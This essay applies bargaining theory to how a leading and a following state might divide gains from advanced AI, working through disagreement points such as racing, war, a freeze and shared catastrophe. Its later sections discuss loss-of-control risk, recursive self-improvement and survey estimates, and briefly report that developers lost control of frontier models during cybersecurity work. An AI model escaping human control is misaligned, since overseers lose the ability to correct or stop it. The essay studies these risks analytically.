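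Gauthier also allowed people to worsen another's position if they must to avoid worsening their own. The United States defends its controls on roughly these grounds, saying they keep advanced chips out of weapons that could threaten it. A leading state that offered to lift its controls in return for a larger share of the gains would weaken this defence.

Suppose that blocking sales from other countries adds 5 units to the leader's value in a race and takes 5 from the follower's. If the proviso excludes that effect, the values change from 45 and 25 to 40 and 30, and the split moves from 60/40 to 55/45. Gauthier's own rule for dividing the surplus minimizes the largest relative concession, but when two sides divide a fixed total, it also gives them equal gains. The proviso can also help the leader, because it excludes anything the follower gains by stealing model weights.

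Gauthier argued that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on factors such as ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. This is plausible for AI, since a deal whose terms reflect a lead of a few months may not last once that lead is gone.

Gauthier's critics doubt that the proviso can do as much as he wanted. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the proviso gives people wide freedom to use physical things but few rights against interference by others. If so, the leader may use its chips as it likes but has little protection under the proviso against a follower that interferes with them. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, treats the definition of fairness as a coordination problem, so several baselines could work if everyone settles on the same one. This is probably the best argument for using today's holdings as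 the baseline, since they are easier to observe than a world in which the other state never existed. Buchanan also expected people to settle on arrangements that are simple and known to everyone, but only if both sides prefer them to conflict.

### When a worse alternative makes terms look fair

The political philosopher Brian Barry opened *Theories of Justice* (1989) with a quarrel between neighbours. In Pelligra's retelling, in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, one wants quiet and the other likes loud music. If the noisy neighbour has more time and energy to quarrel, the other will eventually give way. Both are then better off than they would be with a daily feud, but the terms reflect only who could hold out longer. Pelligra compares this to a poor, indebted country that accepts harsh conditions from a lender because default would hurt the country far more than the lender.

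Barry concluded that an agreement is not fair just because both sides prefer it to the alternative. He proposed asking which principles well-informed people could not reasonably reject if they met as equals. By this standard, a follower that accepts 40 units shows only that it prefers 40 to its fallback. Measuring gains from today's holdings does not ensure fairness either, because those holdings reflect earlier differences in wealth and power.

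Export controls could pass or fail Barry's test, depending on their purpose. Two equal states could both accept a principle that lets either withhold technology the other might turn into weapons. They would have much less reason to accept a principle that lets either withhold technology to get better terms on something else.

The contract theorist John Rawls also refused to let bargaining power decide the split. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) quotes Rawls's rejection of "threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. Otsuka measures the gains from cooperation against an equal division. If the two states start with equal claims, the split is 50/50.

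But Rawls was writing about the institutions of a single society, and treating states equally can treat their people unequally. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so equal shares would give each American about four times as much as each Chinese citizen. *Gains from trade*, an essay on bargaining between very unequal parties, gives an extreme example in which a slug that may or may not own one leaf meets a civilisation that spans a galaxy. A rule that weights them equally would devote a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production to the slug.

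The table applies these starting points to the race in the running example.

| Starting point | Leader's value | Follower's value | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the race would produce (Buchanan) | 45 | 25 | 60/40 |
| The race without the blocked sales (Gauthier) | 40 | 30 | 55/45 |
| Today's holdings, frozen | 20 | 15 | 52.5/47.5 |
| Equal claims (Rawls) | Equal | Equal | 50/50 |

If the race is worth 45 units to the leader and 25 to the other state, both would accept any of the four splits, because both prefer any deal that gives the leader between 45 and 75 units to racing. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the race would be worth 55 units to the leader and 15 to the other state. The leader would then refuse the splits that give it 52.5 or 50 units, however fair the reasoning behind them. A fair starting point can help two states choose among deals that both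 would sign, but it cannot make either accept less than its real fallback.

### Measuring from the present in a much richer future

The engineer Eric Drexler compares outcomes with the present for a different reason. He argues that AI could increase total resources so much that rivals would gain little by fighting over shares. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018) compares a 50 per cent expansion with a thousandfold one. If one side takes 90 per cent of everything after a 50 per cent expansion, the other can end up worse off than it is today. After a thousandfold expansion, even a side left with 10 per cent is far richer than it is today, and the side with 90 per cent gets little extra satisfaction from its larger share. Since trying to grab that share risks a conflict, Drexler concludes that each side should aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others.

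The argument uses logarithmic utility, so every doubling of resources is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Drexler does not calculate a split, but Nash's formula can, with the present as the disagreement point. Suppose the leader holds 0.7 of today's resources and the follower 0.3, and a deal would raise the total from 1 to T. If the leader gets x, the product of their gains is

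(ln x − ln 0.7)(ln(T − x) − ln 0.3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the product is largest when

x ln(x/0.7) = (T − x) ln((T − x)/0.3)

A 1.5-fold expansion gives x = 0.965, a split of about 64/36. A thousandfold expansion gives x = 526.5, a split of about 53/47. Most of today's inequality disappears from the division in the second case because both states gain so much that their starting points have little effect on the split.

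This result does not depend on logarithmic utility. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the split after thousandfold growth would be 50.02/49.98. Logarithmic utility helps the leader slightly, because the follower starts out poorer, gets more satisfaction from each unit and is therefore more eager to settle.

With logarithmic utility, the leader has less reason to risk a greedy demand when the gains from AI are larger. Suppose the leader can either sign the Nash split or demand 90 per cent, and that a failed demand leaves both states with what they have now. In the 1.5-fold case, signing raises the leader's utility by 0.321 and a successful demand raises it by 0.657, so the demand is worthwhile if its chance of failure is below about 51 per cent. In the thousandfold case, the gains are 6.62 and 7.16, so the demand is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about 7.5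 per cent.

All of this assumes that the states would stay as they are without a deal, but a race would also produce powerful AI. Suppose the race would deliver two-thirds of the thousandfold expansion and leave the shares at 70/30. Without a deal, the leader would then have 467 and the follower 200. A deal would produce only 1.5 times as much as the race, so the split would return to 64/36.

| Total with a deal | Without a deal | Split | Failure risk below which demanding 90 per cent pays |
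| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | Present: 0.7 and 0.3 | 64/36 | 51% |
| 1,000 | Present: 0.7 and 0.3 | 53/47 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | Race: 467 and 200 | 64/36 | 51% |
| 1,000 | Race that widens the gap: 600 and 67 | 80/20 | 30% |

The case for generosity therefore depends on how much richer a deal would make the two states than a race would, not on how much richer they would be than today. Drexler's argument is stronger if a race would probably end in war or disaster, since a deal would then be many times better than the alternative.

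In a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler stresses that the argument applies to a single decision spanning the whole expansion. A thousandfold expansion is roughly 17 successive expansions of 50 per cent. If governments bargained over each one separately, they would face the stronger temptation every time. Drexler also concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. Two states that cared only about which was stronger would gain nothing from a larger total.

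### Fallbacks that reward threats less

In Nash's model of chosen threats, a state can improve its terms by finding new ways to hurt the other. Some theorists have looked for a disagreement point that rewards this less. To exclude threats, they have to be able to recognise them, and *Gains from trade* suggests that the default most clearly separates a threat from an offer. For example, withholding chips is a threat if chip sales are the default, but selling them is an offer if the default is no sales. The theorists therefore need a way to choose the default that does not depend on threats.

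One attempt is *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* by Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. It starts from the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a rule for sharing the gains in games where players can pay each other. With two players and freely divisible gains, the CoCo value gives the same result as Nash's solution with threats. It is also closely related to Nash's original formula. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) shows that, among solutions that do not depend on the scale used to measure each side's payoffs, only Nash's satisfies a condition modelled on the CoCo value.

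Diffractor traces the problem to an assumption behind the CoCo value, that having more options never hurts a player. An extra option can hurt in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves because the other driver can't. If that driver acquires a steering wheel, the opponent no longer has this reason to give way and can start demanding that he swerve some of the time.

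The proposed remedy is to count a fallback only if each side's action would be its best response once talks had failed. The two sides may also coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium.

When the race is safe, both states would still race, so the split remains 60/40. When the race carries the 5 per cent yearly risk of disaster, racing is no longer the best response to a rival that races. The fallback of −27.5 and −37.5 therefore no longer applies, and neither does the 55/45 split based on it. If a fair coin decided which state would race alone, the average fallback would be 32.5 and 27.5, and the split would be 52.5/47.5, which happens to match the split for a freeze.

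The theory doesn't require a fair coin, however. If the signal chose the leader three times out of four, neither state would have a reason to disobey it, and the split would be about 64/36. Diffractor calls choosing among these equilibria one of two big unsolved problems. The other is extending the method to more than two players, where the value of an alliance depends on what everyone outside it does. For example, what the United States and the Netherlands could achieve together on chips depends on whether China, Japan and Taiwan act separately or as a group.

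One reader of the post also objected that players can choose their policies in advance, and that committing to drive straight on may be the best policy. The reader added that players would have a reason to change their preferences before the bargain. If a government made itself truly eager to race, its threat to race would no longer be a bluff, because racing would be its best response.

Diffractor later developed another solution, ROSE, whose result stays the same even if the players gain buttons that destroy each other's payoffs. ROSE remained vulnerable to some conditional threats, and Diffractor described a possible replacement as unfinished. Ignoring threats can also leave producers with little payment for work they have already done. Suppose a baker has made a loaf and can give it to a customer or throw it away. Refusing to hand it over looks like a threat to destroy it, so under ROSE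 the customer owes him about a cent. He would do better to agree on a price before he bakes, when refusing would at least save the ingredients. A leader with a finished AI model is in a similar position, because sharing access costs it little compared with what it spent on development.

One suggestion in the replies to the original post is to base the disagreement point on what really happens when bargaining breaks down, which would avoid much of this theory. But when two sides agree, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so the estimate has to come from other negotiations that failed, and no two states have yet tried and failed to divide the gains from AI.

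## Shared catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as the no-deal outcome

Losing control of a very capable AI system could ruin both states, whichever of them built it. Suppose that such a catastrophe is certain without a deal and would leave each state at −100. A deal then creates a surplus of 300, each side gains 150, and the split is 50/50. The leader has no advantage in bargaining because its lead is worth nothing if the catastrophe happens. If the follower would lose only 80, each side gains 140 and the split is 40/60 in the follower's favor.

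It isn't obvious whether the United States or China would lose more from a shared catastrophe, since the United States has the larger economy but China has far more people. If everyone died, each state would lose everything, and there is no agreed way to measure that loss in the same units as the income and technology they are dividing.

### Catastrophe as a risk of racing

Few people think a catastrophe is certain, so it makes more sense to treat it as one way the race could end. Let p now stand for the chance of catastrophe, not the chance of winning. Let w_i be what the race is worth to side i if it ends safely, and L_i what that side loses if it doesn't. Then

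d_i = (1 − p)w_i − pL_i

d_A − d_B = (1 − p)(w_A − w_B) − p(L_A − L_B)

If the losses are equal, the last term is zero and the leader's edge shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. With the race values of 45 and 25, the leader's share is 50 + 10(1 − p), however large the loss. The table also gives the splits when one side would lose more than the other.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both lose 100 | Leader loses 100, follower 80 | Leader loses 80, follower 100 |
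| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 15 per cent | 58.5/41.5 | 57/43 | 60/40 |
| 50 per cent | 55/45 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| Certain | 50/50 | 40/60 | 60/40 |

In the last column, the split never changes because the follower's additional loss of 20 exactly offsets the 20-unit advantage the leader would lose.

These are the chances of disaster over the whole race, with later disasters counting for less. The 50 per cent row matches the earlier example of a 5 per cent yearly risk at a 5 per cent discount rate. At the same discount rate, 15 per cent corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.9 per cent.

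### When the losses are very large

A loss of 100 units is only as large as the gains from the deal, which is far too small for a disaster like human extinction. To see what happens with larger losses, go back to the case where catastrophe is certain, so that each side's disagreement value is −L_i. Nash's product is then

(u_A + L_A)(u_B + L_B) = L_A L_B [1 + u_A/L_A + u_B/L_B + u_A u_B/(L_A L_B)]

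When the losses are much larger than the gains, the last term in the bracket is negligible. The Nash solution therefore approaches the division that maximises

u_A/L_A + u_B/L_B

Each side's gain counts as a fraction of what it stands to lose, so a given gain counts for less if it goes to the side with more to lose. If the leader would lose 1,000 and the follower 800, a unit adds 1/1,000 to the sum of these fractions if the leader gets it and 1/800 if the follower does. When every unit is worth the same to its owner, the sum is largest if the follower gets all 100 units. If instead each doubling of a state's share is worth the same to it, the division approaches 44 for the leader and 56 for the follower, in inverse proportion to their losses.

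The same limit applies when catastrophe is only a risk, as long as both sides agree on its probability, p, because p then cancels out. But the losses have to be larger before they dominate. At a 15 per cent risk, losses of 1,000 and 800 move the split to 43.5/56.5, while losses of 1,000 each leave it at 58.5/41.5. As with nuclear war, nobody can measure the difference in losses that produces this result, so it is probably most sensible to treat the losses from extinction as equal.

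### When one government is more afraid

The two governments may not agree on p. Suppose that the leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the follower puts it at 50 per cent. Each knows the other's view and neither changes its mind. Then

d_A = 0.95 × 45 − 0.05 × 100 = 37.75

d_B = 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 100 = −37.5

and the split is about 88/12. If the leader were the frightened one, the split would be about 27/73.

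The leader's losses depend far more on how much the two governments' fears of catastrophe differ than on how much fear they share. The leader loses 7.25 units if it alone raises its estimate of the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, but only 1 unit if both governments do.

Each government therefore has an incentive to look unworried. If both believe the risk is 50 per cent, the split should be 55/45, but a leader that convincingly pretends to believe it is 5 per cent can get 88. A follower that does the same can get 73. If both pretend and neither believes the other, their demands add up to 161 units out of 100.

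The main reply is that understating the danger makes it more likely. A government that calls the risk small will find it harder to make its own companies spend money on safety, and its rival will expect it to race. Pretending could also make the talks fail. In the example, the leader privately values a race at −27.5, so it gains from pretending only if the chance that this prevents a deal is below about 28 per cent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units for each side, the leader would still get 55 units by being honest. Even if pretending could win it all 100 units, it would gain only if the chance of preventing a deal were below about 8 per cent.

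### When fear stops the race

So far the two states have raced whenever they failed to agree. But a state that fears a catastrophe enough might hold back even without a deal, and then the catastrophe would no longer be the no-deal outcome.

Conitzer (2026) models this choice in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. Each of two players can start such a project, which brings that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players.

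If the damage from two projects adds up, starting one changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. When r is less than 1, both start, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if r is also above 0.5. When r is more than 1, neither starts, even without a treaty.

The result changes if two projects are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because such systems would either always escape control or never do so. Once one player has started, the other adds no danger by joining. When r is more than 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one is already burning candles, the other may as well do the same. He finds restraint the more natural outcome, and suggests that people might end up racing mainly because they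 are used to pushing ahead.

Conitzer's players are identical, so Nash's formula gives them equal shares in every case. For a leader and a follower, the closest model is in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which asks when a state would pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. It has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is zero if the two states are level.
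- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a given lead improves the odds of winning.
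- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. If both choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds of winning. Pausing slows development but doesn't end it, so if both pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe.

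The 15 per cent risk in a race is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues start from median forecasts of about 5 per cent for human extinction, and argue that a wider class of disasters, such as permanent loss of human control, is more likely. They cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, and an older survey with a 31 per cent estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome. But these forecasts were about AI in general and did not compare a race with a pause. The assumption that a pause is perfectly safe is also optimistic.

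The model has four possible cases:

- In *preemption*, both states race because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In *trust*, each state prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other does. Both outcomes are stable.
- In *subversion*, the leader pauses because it can probably win without taking the risk, while the follower races because that is its best chance of catching up.
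- In *safe harmony*, the danger is so great that both states pause without a treaty.

Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the boundaries between these cases, so we can place the running example among them. A safe win is worth 60 units and a safe loss 10, which makes W five-sixths. The table uses σ = 0.1, one of the values in their charts, and shows how large the loss from a catastrophe has to be for each case.

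| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | Below 69 | 69 to 433 | Never | Above 433 |
| 70 per cent | Below 121 | 121 to 236 | Never | Above 236 |
| 90 per cent | Below 39 | Never | 39 to 173 | Above 173 |

When the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the loss is 100, both states race. The disagreement values are 23.25 and 6.25, and the split is 58.5/41.5, as in the earlier calculation.

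If the loss is 300, both states pause even without a deal, so neither can demand concessions for pausing. Since one of them will still win safely, the fallbacks return to 45 and 25 and the split to 60/40. The leader gets slightly more than it would if the danger were too small to stop the race, because this kind of pause preserves its lead. A pause that left both states with today's AI forever would instead give a 52.5/47.5 split.

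At a loss of 200, pausing and racing are both stable. The split is 60/40 if the states expect a pause and 58.5/41.5 if they expect a race, so their expectations hardly affect the shares. But the surplus from a deal is 30 in the first case and about 100 in the second, because a race would leave both states much worse off than a pause. Pretending to be unworried is also most dangerous at this loss, since it could persuade a rival to race when it would otherwise have paused.

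Subversion is the worst case for a cautious leader. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 90 per cent and the loss is 100. If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The disagreement values are then about 38 for the leader and 19 for the follower, and the split is 60/40, compared with 70/30 if both paused. The follower can ask for a larger share in return for holding back, because otherwise it would race.

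These cases depend on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, and the leader's chance of winning is 70 per cent, the trust case disappears. The follower races alone when the loss is between 125 and 215 units, and both pause above that. This is partly because the model ties speed to risk, so a safer race also gives a state less of a boost.

Roussel and colleagues find that states have more reason to pause when winning brings less of an advantage and when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. They think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so American policy has moved in both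 directions. Their model also assumes that both states hold the same view of the harm, and they leave differing beliefs for future work. In the bargaining example, differing beliefs affect the split more than anything else does.

### How likely people think loss of control is

Neither government has published an official estimate of p, so the best evidence comes from surveys. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

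If both governments accepted the median, the split in the running example would be 59.5/40.5. At the mean it would be 58.4/41.6, and at 70 per cent it would be 53/47. But if the leader put the risk at zero and the follower put it at 70 per cent, Nash's formula would give the leader everything. The range of expert opinion therefore affects the split much more if the two governments listen to different experts.

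Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and 88 per cent of the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. These answers are weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk points out, the models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys.

Less extreme disasters get higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about the five years to late 2030. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5 per cent from AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent from competition between developers or states. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. That sum is less than 1 per cent of a year's output in either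 country, so these figures are a poor guide to the chance of a disaster that would ruin both states. The category of dangerous capabilities also includes deliberate misuse, not just loss of control.

The views of officials probably matter more for a bargain than those of researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals. Nearly half had experience in the defence department and a third in the president's executive office, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. For 61 per cent, the risk of catastrophe had already reached or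 passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, supported the survey.

Many people inside the industry are also worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic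 researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

The American public shares some of this concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about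 competing with China. These polls covered only Americans, so they can't show which country's public is more afraid.

Official institutions in both countries recognise the danger, but this does not show how likely they think it is. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists four dangers that concern both governments. It calls unpredictable autonomous AI the most debated of the four, though this danger still appears in national threat assessments. A framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for the most advanced systems. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release. In June 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with new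 models before release, but the scheme mainly addresses cybersecurity.

Both governments have also resisted calls to slow down. Trump argues that slowing down would give China an advantage, while China called the American companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Governments that think the risk is small would likely respond this way, but so would governments that are afraid and don't want to show it.

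### The case that the risk is small or manageable

Many AI researchers worry more about other risks than about uncontrolled AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked thousands of them what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what people want and stays under their control. Malicious use, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. 87 per cent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

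O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. That organisation, AI Impacts, defends the result in its *FAQ*. The survey asked about outcomes similar to extinction in four different wordings, and the median answer was 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. This answers the worry that one badly worded question produced the number, but not the objection that researchers may have no special ability to make such forecasts.

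The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also date from June and July 2024, before AI systems did much AI research.

Another argument is that AI lacks the abilities it would need to escape control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) took this view of the systems of its time, while noting that experts' opinions on the next several years ranged from "implausible" to "likely". The argument has since weakened. The Institute for Security and Technology says that after its survey closed, developers lost control of frontier models during cybersecurity work, and its lead author expected that these incidents would have influenced the answers. Still, destroying two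 great powers would require far more than the ability to break into computer systems.

Some sceptics accept that AI will improve itself but doubt that the results will be sudden. The futurist Ramez Naam argues against a runaway process in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In a post quoted by Conitzer, Anthropic argues that even with self-improving AI, bottlenecks such as the years it takes to learn a drug's effects would set the pace of change for most people. Slower change would give governments more time to notice a problem and respond, although bottlenecks in medicine would not necessarily slow an attack on computer networks.

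The risk might also be serious but manageable. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought practical safeguards would reduce the harm, but still put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10 per cent. Many people at AI companies hope AI will do the research needed to keep later systems safe. Conitzer objects that building that AI would be the last safety work people did themselves, so they would have to get it right without fully understanding what might go wrong.

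If the sceptics are right and both governments agree with them, the race remains the no-deal outcome and the split stays close to 60/40. The governments could still have a strong reason to make a deal, because even a 1 per cent chance that each side loses 1,000 units raises the surplus from 30 to about 51, while the leader's share falls only to 59.9.

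## When the outcome is uncertain or the two sides expect different ones

More than one of the four outcomes can occur. Two states that fail to agree would probably start by racing, and the race might end safely, turn into a war or end in loss of control. They might also halt for a while. A government preparing for talks has to weigh these possibilities together, and the other government may weigh them differently.

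Suppose failed talks lead to a freeze 10 per cent of the time and a race 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that two-thirds of races end safely, one-ninth in war and two-ninths in catastrophe. The overall chances are then 10 per cent for a freeze, 60 per cent for a safe race, 10 per cent for war and 20 per cent for catastrophe.

### How a race leads to the other dangers

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also what would make the race so dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before the leader could finish it, as in the theory of deterrence by sabotage. The leader would be safe from attack in only three cases. The rival might not understand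 the stakes, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide the project, but this would be very difficult because it would need enormous data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, but then it must be so close behind that neither side has time to spare for safety.

If the same assumption holds, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt a gradual advance, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Methods that controlled weaker systems might fail after the jump, and there would be little time to develop new ones. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence would put so much power in a few hands that it could end democracy in the United States. For the bargain, this means winning is worth less, at least to everyone who would lose power at home.

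Rendall and colleagues agree with much of the argument but doubt that preventive war would follow. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and strikes or cyberattacks might not stop the project. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and obvious runaway improvement in a rival's AI might lead a government to do so again.

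Katzke and Futerman could answer that a government that dismisses superintelligence has no reason to race for it. But it can still race for ordinary commercial and military advantage, and the loser of that race has much less reason to attack. The chance of war therefore depends partly on what the two governments think they are racing for.

Rendall and colleagues describe three linked risks of racing: a rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI. Faster development of military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state falling behind may be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Racing also takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

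The main objection is that a lead can provide time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of its advantage to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China did not attack in the meantime and if Washington treated safety as an important goal. If the lead is three to eight months, it also leaves little time for safety work, and every month spent on safety improves the follower's chance of winning.

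They also question whether there is a race to superintelligence. China does not seem, from its public behavior, to be trying to get there first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, although it tightened them again in November. They worry that talk of a race could start one. If so, the chance of a race depends on what each government believes about the other.

### Combining the outcomes

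When more than one no-deal outcome is possible, the disagreement point is the average of the outcomes' separate disagreement points, weighted by each outcome's probability. The table uses the values from the earlier examples. The war is one that neither side would choose to start.

| Outcome | Chance | Leader's value | Follower's value | Split if this outcome were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
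| Race that ends safely | 0.6 | 45 | 25 | 60/40 |
| Open conflict | 0.1 | −10 | −10 | 50/50 |
| Frozen status quo | 0.1 | 20 | 15 | 52.5/47.5 |
| Shared catastrophe | 0.2 | −100 | −100 | 50/50 |
| Weighted average | | 8 | −4.5 | 56.25/43.75 |

For the leader, the calculation is

d_A = 0.6 × 45 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × (−100) = 8

and the same steps give −4.5 for the follower. The surplus is 96.5, so each side gains 48.25.

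Averaging the four splits gives the same answer:

0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 56.25

This works because the split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, and each unit of that difference shifts the split by the same amount. It works only if each state values every unit equally and a deal is possible under each outcome.

The leader gets more than half only because a safe race is possible and, to a small extent, because a freeze is possible. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from catastrophe to a safe race gives the leader only one more unit, the same as when catastrophe was the only danger.

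The links between the outcomes matter more. Suppose the winner of a safe race would get 80 units instead of 60, and the loser nothing. If the chance of each outcome stays the same, the leader's share rises to 59.85. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, a bigger prize also makes war and loss of control more likely. If the chance of a safe race falls to 30 per cent, while the chance of war rises to 20 and that of catastrophe to 40, the leader gets 55.05, slightly less than it would get in the bargain with the smaller prize.

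### Settling before the uncertainty clears

Two states that don't know which fallback applies might wait until they find out, for example by putting off the deal until a research programme has shown whether advanced AI is controllable. With the numbers above, waiting makes no difference on average, because the later splits average out to the one they would agree on today.

Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, studied this choice in general. They proposed a condition called disagreement point concavity, which Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain as follows. Each side should do at least as well by settling immediately, on the basis of expected payoffs, as by waiting for the uncertainty to clear. Suppose the disagreement point will turn out to be d with probability π and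 e otherwise, and write F(d) for the payoffs that a bargaining rule gives when the disagreement point is d. The condition is

F(πd + (1 − π)e) ≥ πF(d) + (1 − π)F(e)

for both sides.

With a fixed total and units of constant value, Nash's solution makes the two sides of this expression equal. Settling early can be strictly better when the frontier of possible deals is curved. The frontier is the set of deals where neither state can gain without the other losing, plotted by how much each state values them. It bulges outwards if each extra unit is worth less to a state than the one before. The average of two points on such a curve lies inside it, so both states always prefer some immediate deal to waiting.

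For example, suppose that each state's satisfaction is the square root of the units it gets, so that 100 units are worth only twice as much as 25. Without a deal, one state will have 36 units and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to get the 36. If they wait to find out which, Nash's solution gives about 76 units to the state with the better fallback and 24 to the other. Their satisfaction is then 8.73 and 4.88, an average of 6.80. If they settle now, their expected fallbacks are equal, so each gets 50 units and a satisfaction of 7.07. Because waiting is a gamble, it is only as good for each state as getting 46.3 units for certain, so settling early is worth 3.7 units to each.

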